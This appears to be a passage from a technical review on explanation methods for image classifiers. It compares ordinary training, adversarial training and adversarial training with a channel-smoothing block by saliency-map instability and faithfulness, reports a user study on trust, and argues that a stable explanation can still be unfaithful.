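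Bhusal and colleagues started from adversarial training, which makes saliency maps sparser and steadier under random noise. They found that it also has a cost. Explanations changed more relative to changes in the network's output. To reduce this, they added a block that blurs each channel $A$ after an early layer, mixes the blurred channels and adds them to the originals:

$$\tilde A = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big),$$

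where $G_\sigma$ is a Gaussian blur and the convolution learns how to mix the channels. The table gives results for plain gradients. Lower is better for instability. For faithfulness, higher is better, and the score reflects how quickly accuracy falls when the highest-scoring pixels are removed.

| Images | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
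| | Faithfulness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Smoothing recovered most of the lost stability on two datasets and almost none on CIFAR-10. It never made explanations more stable than the ordinary network's on this measure. It also had little effect on robust accuracy, which fell from 54.3% to 53.9% on CIFAR-10. The other stability test added random noise to the images, so neither test shows how well the explanations resist deliberate manipulation.

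In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% found the smoothed maps easiest to understand, 27% preferred those from adversarial training alone, and 15% preferred the ordinary ones. Average trust in the classification, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.14, 3.08 and 2.02 respectively. These ratings show that people like clearer maps, but they are not evidence that the maps are faithful to the network, because Adebayo and colleagues had found that maps can look convincing even when the network's weights are random.

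### How a stable explanation can be unfaithful

An explanation method that always highlighted the centre of the image would pass every stability test but reveal nothing about the network. The last row of the learning-rate table comes close to this, since the ResNet-50 with smooth activations swapped in after training had a sensitivity of 0.00 but an accuracy of 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore report accuracy alongside sensitivity. But accuracy doesn't show whether an explanation is right, because a network can classify well and have a steady map that highlights features it doesn't use.

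A faithful explanation must also change when the network starts to rely on different features. If an attack makes a classifier respond to noise in the grass instead of a dog's head, a map that still highlights the head is wrong, even though it is stable. Smoothing only the explanation, for example by averaging it over noisy copies of the image, can hide such a change and leave the network as vulnerable as before. Training the network to be smoother can prevent the change itself. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to plant known features in the training data of a stabilised network, attack both its predictions and its explanations, and check whether the attributions still identify the features it uses.
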